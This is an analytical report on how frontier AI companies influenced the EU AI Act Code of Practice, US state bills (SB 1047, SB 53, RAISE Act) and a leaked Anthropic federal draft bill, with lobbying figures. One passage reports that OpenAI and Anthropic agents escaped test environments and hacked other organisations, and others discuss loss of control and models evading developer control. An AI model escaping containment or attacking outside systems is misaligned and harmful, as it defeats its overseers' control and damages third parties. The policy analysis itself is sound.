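
In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance, wrote what became the safety chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who had asked the US Senate in 2023 for far more safety research, chaired the technical safeguards group. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the disputed 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, was a vice-chair for transparency. None of the 13 worked for a frontier developer at the time. The leaders of the three safety groups called themselves independent experts "with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

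The drafting then went through several rounds:

1. The chairs published a first draft in November 2024 and a second in December.
2. Participants sent written comments after each draft and attended working-group meetings and plenaries. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.
3. The third draft came out in March 2025, about a month late.
4. The chairs took a last round of comments and wrote the final version in private. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

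Most accounts put the number of participants at about 1,000. Written comments declined as the process went on. The risk-assessment group received about 150 feedback forms on the second draft and just over 100 on the third. Participants may have been happier with the later text, or they may have run out of time or lost hope of influencing it.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models. It had no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for judging whether a company has kept its commitments. The chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version and said they had sharpened the commitments on reporting instead. Whether this weakened the code depends on what companies report. Companies can easily meet a poor target without making anything safer, but without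 targets, officials must decide for themselves what counts as good enough, and they may lack the expertise.

The final safety chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. The reduction is weak evidence of a change in strictness, because drafters can merge two commitments without dropping either. Judging strictness requires looking at individual provisions.

### The campaigners' investigation

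On 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final version, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation of the process. *Coded for Privileged Access* drew on interviews with participants and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. It concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and had successfully lobbied for a weaker code.

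The investigation's best evidence concerns access. Nearly 400 organisations joined the drafting process, but only model providers were invited to the workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. According to the investigators' sources, they didn't receive minutes of the workshops either, although organisers had promised to share them.

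Civil society groups could attend the larger meetings but couldn't do much there. They submitted questions in advance through the online tool Slido, and other participants voted on them. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though some sources said it occasionally avoided controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before participants had received the document under discussion. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one of them said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

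The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, called the procedure "flawed and AI-industry favoring" in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Its secretary general told the investigators that she never received a full list of participants, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. This put the council at a disadvantage to Google and Microsoft, which had no trouble finding each other and used identical wording in one of their requests.

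Critics also claimed in Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading American companies had one-to-one meetings with officials and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, these companies could comment on a version their critics hadn't seen, which would be a larger advantage than an extra workshop.

In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but a workshop with the chairs was worth much more than a place in a plenary where hundreds of organisations competed for ten questions. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement to the investigators as a possible compromise, since the AI Act hadn't obliged anyone to include civil society.

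The investigation is limited as evidence because both groups exist to expose corporate influence, many of their sources were anonymous, and they finished before the final text appeared. The invitation list is more useful than the complaints for judging whether safety research helps companies gain access. It included Anthropic, Meta and SoftBank, a Japanese investor with no reputation for alignment research. The AI Office let companies in because they built general-purpose models or had a stake in doing so. Nobody seems to have found evidence that it gave the safety-minded companies more time or took their views more seriously.

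### The complaint about the consultants

The investigators also looked at who had helped the AI Office run the process. The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Microsoft had picked Wavestone to help introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and gave it a partner award in 2024, the year drafting began. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large technology companies were paying corporate members of CEPS.

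In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of poor administration in EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected their bid (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

People who dealt with the contractors said their work was mostly organisational. The contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A conflict of interest could matter most in the summarising, because the chairs had hundreds of submissions to get through and a summary could determine what they noticed. The investigators produced no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that ties to industry aren't automatically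 a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, doesn't appear to have published a decision on this complaint. She listed her office's three open inquiries into AI for The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none was about the consultancies.

One of the three did concern the code, but it came from a different complaint. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, while the code seemed to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho asked it to explain why, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.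 She closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to her office's announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

The energy dispute was minor, but the Commission's answer implies that access to the drafters is more valuable than it would be in an ordinary legislative process, where members of parliament can amend a single line. If officials may only accept or reject the whole code, a company that gets a favourable clause into the final draft has little reason to fear losing it at approval. Rejecting the code over one clause would have left every company without guidance weeks before the law took effect.

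### Replies, and complaints from the other side

The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had taken part on equal terms and through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Whether anyone was structurally favoured is a matter of judgment, but the claim that everyone used the same channels is hard to reconcile with provider-only workshops, unless Regnier meant only written comments and plenaries.

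A better defence is that the chairs needed to know whether companies could do what the code required, and companies would say more about their unreleased systems without their critics in the room. Otherwise, an expert who had never trained a large model might have demanded something impossible. This would justify separate workshops but not withholding all the minutes, because the chairs could have removed trade secrets and circulated the rest.

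Companies, meanwhile, complained that the code was too strict. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. After the final version came out, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, said the code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers. A week earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked the Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years.

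The complaints from companies and campaigners mostly show how each side wanted the text to change next, and they are weak evidence that the drafters found a fair balance. Companies have a reason to call any rule too heavy while its enforcement is still undecided, and campaigners have a reason to call any concession a defeat.

The threat not to sign gave companies influence that had nothing to do with research or trust. A voluntary code that the main developers ignored would have embarrassed the Commission. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory. According to Tech Policy Press, some people in Brussels saw the large companies' support as a vote on the Commission's political agenda. The US government also helped the companies. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code in April 2025, and Vice President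 JD Vance had warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI.

Under these conditions, a company with no safety research could have won concessions if its absence from the list of signatories would have been noticed. Meta had more of this leverage than Anthropic, which had long argued for similar rules and would have found it awkward to refuse to sign.

### The safety chapter and the companies' own frameworks

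Company safety work is most visible in the basic design of the safety chapter, which requires each signatory to write a safety framework, as several companies had already done voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind published its own in 2024. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, it said the mandatory frameworks built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

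The chapter goes further than the voluntary documents in several ways:

| | Companies' frameworks before the code | The code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Whatever the company chooses, usually weapons, hacking and some form of AI autonomy | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus other systemic risks that the company identifies |
| Acceptable level of risk | The company decides | The company decides, but has to justify its choice to the AI Office |
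| Outside evaluators | Optional | Required, with some exceptions |
| Reporting | The company chooses what to publish | The framework and a report on each model go to the AI Office, as do serious incidents |
| Cost of breaking it | Embarrassment | Possible action by the Commission under the AI Act |

The row on acceptable risk is the most favourable to companies. The chapter requires them to define their own limits in advance and explain them, but it sets no common limit for the industry, so two companies could adopt different limits for the same danger and both comply. One could call this self-regulation with documentation requirements, though a common numerical limit would have been largely arbitrary because there was no agreed way to measure most of these risks in 2025.

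On harmful manipulation, the code did not simply adopt companies' existing practices. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked by its own framework in April 2025, but three months later the final chapter still required every signatory to assess manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The code may or may not have prompted this addition, but the order is the reverse of what one would expect if the rules always copied companies' research.

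The chapter also gives alignment a larger role than American testing does. Loss of control is one of the four dangers that every signatory must assess. The chapter lists misalignment with human intentions and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the tendencies that companies should consider when looking for risks. A company can't evaluate those tendencies properly without doing some alignment research or using other people's. The code therefore gives signatories a legal reason to fund some of this work even if it earns them no goodwill from officials.

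Company research probably influenced these provisions, but so did other people's. Bengio and several of the vice-chairs had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years, and 16 companies had already promised governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they would publish safety frameworks. A drafter could have taken the idea from that agreement without reading any company's policy. Anthropic and the others contributed a working example, which made it harder to argue that frameworks were impractical. Senator Blumenthal had similarly used the companies' voluntary promises in 2023 as proof that binding rules were achievable.

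A chapter that resembles a company's existing framework is cheaper for that company to follow, but this chapter's effect on competition was probably modest because nearly all the companies subject to it were large and most already had frameworks. Small developers were mostly exempt.

### Discrimination and copyright through the drafts

Two provisions show more directly how the text changed. Corporate Europe Observatory traced both from the second draft to the third, and the final version is public.

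| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four named risks, though companies must still look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |
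| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Proportionate technical safeguards, and a ban in the company's terms of use |

The first case looks bad for the drafters because Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for the code to treat large-scale, illegal discrimination as an optional risk, and the third draft did. It required a company to check for such risks only if the company could reasonably foresee them and they were "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights group Article 19 objected that this let companies decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

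The companies probably influenced the change, given its timing and how closely it matched their request, but the chairs also had a legitimate reason to make it unprompted. The phrase about high-impact capabilities comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Discrimination arguably fits that definition less well than biological weapons do, because a fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a powerful one. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the chairs had read it before writing the first two drafts. Something changed their minds between December and March, and the companies' papers are an obvious possible cause.

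Revisions to the code both weakened and strengthened its copyright measures. Google and Microsoft said that the early wording would reverse the usual burden of proof by making them prove their compliance. The third draft replaced firm duties with "reasonable efforts". The final text went further in the companies' favour by dropping the measure on third-party datasets, but it tightened the measure on output again by adding technical safeguards and restoring a ban on infringing uses. The April investigation had to stop at the third draft, so it does not cover this partial recovery.

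Safety research played no visible part in either change. In the passages the investigators quoted, the lobbying papers argued that the code exceeded the scope of the AI Act, would stifle innovation and shifted the burden of proof. These are legal and economic arguments, like most of those AIAL found in news coverage of the Act. A company could have used research to argue against the discrimination measure, for instance by showing that existing tests for subtle bias are unreliable, but there's no sign that Google or Microsoft did so.

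Company research therefore mainly influenced provisions that placed requirements on developers, while the documented loosening came from ordinary lobbying. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' case, in which safety work is the means of weakening the rules, but it doesn't settle the matter. The provider workshops were the obvious place for a company to present technical findings, and the other participants never saw minutes. The AI Office also holds hundreds of feedback forms, and comparing these with the drafts clause by clause would give a much better answer than two examples can.

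The companies' frameworks might also have influenced the discrimination decision in a way that would not appear in any lobbying paper. The frameworks concentrated on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI, and hardly dealt with discrimination. Drafters who used them as a model of good practice would have started with similar priorities. However, many independent safety researchers shared those priorities, so one can't attribute the final list to companies alone.

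### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Google signed despite saying that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. It said that it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Apple, which had a place on the list for the provider workshops, doesn't appear among the signatories either.

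Officials can learn rather little from a signature on the safety chapter about how much a company cares about safety. A signature would be better evidence if companies with little alignment research had avoided the chapter, but xAI, which had published much less than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, accepted that chapter and no other. It evidently found the copyright commitments harder to make. Meta refused to sign, although it had published its own safety framework five months earlier. A company with no systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter. The Commission then expects it to name the models that will follow the measures, so the company decides how far its commitment reaches.

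Signing the code also binds a company less than it appears to. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It would still have to obey the Act, but withdrawing would be embarrassing, which gives the signature some value as a public promise. The AI Office also said it would treat companies that hadn't carried out every commitment immediately after signing as acting in good faith.

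### What a signature was worth

Nobody could tell in the first year how much the promised trust was worth, because the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 but the AI Office got its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 had until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. Under the Act, the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce the fine for a company that breaks the rules.

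The first companies to attract the AI Office's attention, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the full code. In October 2026 the office was looking into them after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) added on 6 December that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

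Signing the code and having a record of alignment research did not keep either company out of trouble, even though Anthropic had also reached an agreement with the Commission over Mythos in June. The Commission had offered signatories fewer questions in ordinary circumstances, not immunity, and an AI agent breaking into another company's systems is not an ordinary circumstance. It is unclear whether signatories get gentler treatment, because no similar incident at Meta or another company outside the code is available for comparison.

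Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and officials then used those disclosures as grounds for questions. A company that hid a similar failure would have received no letter from Brussels unless the failure was discovered. If formal investigations follow, other developers may conclude that being open about alignment failures works against them. The Act and the code reduce this problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents, but only for incidents that the requirement covers.

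It is disputed whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned that reading in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover some of the failures that alignment researchers worry about most, those of powerful models still being tested. Officials would then have to rely on companies to report such failures voluntarily, whether or not the companies had signed the code.

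## Bills and political spending: what companies sought with their access

Companies can make requests privately in workshops, but they usually have to take a public position on a bill. Companies that use a reputation for safety to capture regulators would likely ask for weaker duties or for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, while companies that sincerely worry about AI would likely support duties that bind them too.

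This test is hard to apply. Support for a duty means little if the company already fulfils it. A company may also ask for a weaker bill because it expects a stronger one to fail. Anthropic has given this reason more than once, and outsiders can't easily check it.

### SB 1047

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue those that failed to comply. In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic offered to support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted the state to punish harm after it happened and mostly not to intervene earlier, unless a developer had no safety plan, lied about its plan or posed an imminent danger. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the plan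 would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division.

Legislators granted much of this in August. They removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, though the office could still seek a court order against dangerous conduct. They also dropped the proposed agency and gave some of its work to a board inside an existing one. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

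The other large developers were more hostile to the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Google registered as opposed unless legislators amended it, and Meta registered "concerns". Elon Musk, whose company xAI had published little alignment research, endorsed it. OpenAI and Google had much longer research records than xAI, so a company's record was a poor guide to its position.

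Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement against itself and got it. Its proposal on reasonable care would also have rewarded developers with good safety plans, and Anthropic had published the first such plan. Read alone, the company's first letter therefore looks like capture. But a company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation could have joined the others in opposing the bill, and Anthropic later told the governor that the bill was probably worth having.

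Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X in December 2026, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that he had spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks and had drafted most of the letter of amendments himself. He had concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and he did not think Anthropic was large enough yet to count. He therefore tried to find terms that the larger companies could accept, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also wrote that one investor had made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

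The public letters fit this account, but only the people involved can confirm the private conversations. From outside, it is hard to tell a company that weakens a bill to save it from one that weakens it for its own convenience. The concessions won over no large developer, and they did not save the bill, which the governor vetoed.

### SB 53 and the practices companies already had

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that drew on the report from Newsom's working group. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report before deploying a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report safety violations. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

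Large developers already routinely did much of what SB 53 required, as Maginative noted in *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Anthropic acknowledged this, writing that the law formalised "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

Compliance was therefore a small burden for these companies. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and similar rules, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. It also had to report incidents and could be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

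More importantly, endorsing SB 53 meant accepting a limit on Anthropic's freedom to stop its safety and disclosure work. Anthropic argued that without a law, companies might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as competition grew. A company that secretly planned such cuts would have had a reason to oppose the bill, so the endorsement is some evidence that Anthropic did not plan them. That evidence is limited because the law binds Anthropic to its compliance framework but leaves it free to loosen its voluntary policy.

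SB 53 is also a poor example of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic praised its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, and most of Anthropic's large rivals already had safety frameworks of their own. A company trying to use the law against its competitors would have wanted requirements that those competitors would struggle to meet.

Earlier in September, AiNews reported, legislators had removed a requirement that developers submit to outside audits, which might have been harder to meet. Amodei says that Anthropic had supplied a stronger draft early on, and that Wiener had to compromise until at least one other large AI company dropped its opposition. If he is right, Anthropic's support helped the bill advance, but companies that liked it less decided how strong it could be. Companies had gained similar leverage over the drafters of the EU code by threatening not to sign it.

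In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both. It was asking for its voluntary cooperation to count in place of a state's binding rules, much as Yew and Judge would predict. California did not adopt the general exemption, though SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a comparable federal rule on incident reporting.

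### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark criticised it as too broad and said large fines for minor, technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies.

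If Gounardes was right, Clark's objection protected Anthropic more than any start-up. The objection is consistent with Anthropic wanting lighter penalties, but not with the theory that it wanted to burden small rivals. Trade groups that represented Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

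| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE Act (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it before it passed | Clark criticised the original, and the company welcomed the signed version |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed, and asked for other agreements to count as compliance | Welcomed the signed version |
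| Google | Opposed unless amended | Trade groups it backs opposed it | Trade groups it backs opposed the original |
| Meta | Registered concerns | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Trade groups it backs opposed the original |

Anthropic was the most supportive of the four companies on every bill, but it was more comfortable with disclosure requirements than with strong penalties. OpenAI's positions are harder to explain by its research, because it resisted both California bills despite having a long record of alignment work and having asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

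### Asking for more in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more than disclosure. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mandatory tests for loss of control, like the EU code, would give developers a direct legal reason to do alignment research, whereas SB 53 gives them only an indirect one. Axios expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

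Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals published the same month, would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and grow with repeated violations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. A start-up would be exempt unless it had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds weaken the accusation of lock-in as it applies to start-ups, and a fine tied to revenue could hurt Anthropic itself.

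The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic also told Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all favoured overriding state laws in 2025, when the realistic alternative was a light federal rule or none.

State bills kept dividing the companies. When Massachusetts considered a stronger law in 2026, Anthropic supported it. OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Amodei calls the Illinois law the strongest in the country and says Anthropic played a key role in passing it. If he is right about its strength, OpenAI's fallback in Massachusetts was stricter than the Californian bill it had opposed a year earlier. Companies' objections seem to depend a good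 deal on which laws other states have already passed.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would work roughly like this:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. A developer may pay its own evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.
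2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must report it to Commerce within 72 hours.
3. If Commerce wants to block the model, it must petition a federal court and make the case itself. No other agency or official may suspend the model.
4. The court decides whether to block it.

The government could win only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

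The bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July with four colleagues. For that bill, the table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

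| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who oversees them |
| Report of an imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage |
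| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a court first | Commerce can issue an order, which the developer can then challenge |
| Later changes to the rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model | The Under Secretary writes rules for evaluators and safety frameworks |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some of them | Bars states from imposing new duties of this kind |

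Some of the terms that sounded worst in news coverage were in both bills. Anthropic took its threshold of 50 casualties from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same one. Both bills would have developers hire their own evaluators and would make Commerce the only federal agency with the power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. The serious differences are in who checks the evaluators and who has to act first when one of them warns of a danger.

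Suppose an evaluator discovers on a Monday that a model can evade its developer's control and might cause a catastrophe. Under either bill, the Commerce Department would learn of it by Thursday. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order immediately if the danger left no time for notice. The order could last 45 days, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify it. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would first have to prepare a petition and convince a judge, and people could keep using the model until the judge acted.

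A developer could lose weeks of business because of a mistaken order under the FRONTIER Act. A slow case under Anthropic's draft looks much worse, because both bills reserve this power for imminent catastrophes and a delay could leave the public exposed to one.

### Objections and Anthropic's defence

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on payments tied to results wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could pay a fixed fee to whichever firm had been easiest on others, and replace it the next year if it proved strict. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem by letting an official withhold licences, and would have Congress's watchdog report annually on whether evaluators were independent of the industry.

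Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. The court would also give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. Calvin thought the draft's limits on states would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they already were.

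Hashim added that the draft left no way to strengthen its standards except another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, argued that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. This may be the most damaging objection, because Anthropic often says that AI is advancing too fast for static rules. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. The last two are closely connected to alignment, so Anthropic may have improved the bill in the areas it knew best.

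An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a fuller reply from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that the text did not include everything the company wanted in law.

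He conceded most on preemption. He promised to rewrite that part to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to revisit the casualty threshold. He said that the blocking power needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government never used it. He compared the process to how US law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

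Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, rejected the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to block a model first and argue in court later. He also noted that an evaluator the developer had chosen might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

Amodei defended his position in December by arguing that agencies with unlimited power to block products often become lax because nobody makes them follow a disciplined process, whereas having to justify their decisions to a court makes them more rigorous. That is a fair argument against unlimited power, but the FRONTIER Act limits the government's power by requiring a written finding, putting the burden of proof on the government and allowing appeals. Amodei would need to show that going to court before a block works better than going afterwards, and his general argument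 doesn't show that.

Anthropic's chief executive also admitted that the preemption language was too broad and that the company should not have packaged the text as something like a complete bill. He wrote that he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He had spent weeks on SB 1047, so the fact that he did not read this text makes a deliberate plan less likely. Still, a company with a large reputation for safety sent Congress a text on catastrophic risk that its chief executive had not checked.

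### Applying the test to the draft

As capture theory predicts, the draft proposed weaker duties than the leading bill already contained. Contrary to the theory, it would not have burdened rivals more than Anthropic, since every frontier developer would have had the same protection from being blocked. The draft would have allowed blocking only for models that posed an imminent risk, while Anthropic's public framework referred to a significant risk. The leaked text suggests that Anthropic asked for different things in private than in public on blocking and preemption, though Amodei insists that its requests have always been the same.

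Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic had become afraid of the government. After the Pentagon's action against it earlier in the year, the company had good reason to want a judge between itself and a hostile official. That motive differs from wanting to escape safety rules, but the public would get the same weak law either way.

The company's request had changed no law by early December, so it doesn't amount to capture, but it did show how much access the company had. Congressional offices asked an AI developer to put its ideas into legislative language, which is about as close to writing the rules as a private company can get. However, they were asking about its policy proposals, and nobody has pointed to any particular alignment research that prompted them to ask. Outsiders could compare the text with the alternatives only because somebody leaked it.

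The FRONTIER Act has critics and poor prospects. LawAI described the Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader version, as the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. That version would have limited preemption to three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act was still in House committees in the autumn, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

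In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune worked on another bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Negotiators wanted preemption, a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Anthropic's draft therefore reached Congress when no strong bill was close to passing, and a weaker text from a trusted company might have become the easy compromise.

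### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies with a reputation for safety research also pay for influence, as other companies do. US law requires them to disclose their federal lobbying spending each quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives the totals for the second quarter of 2026 and the change since the first quarter, so readers can calculate the first-quarter totals.

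| Company | First quarter of 2026 (approximate) | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.0 million | $5.99 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

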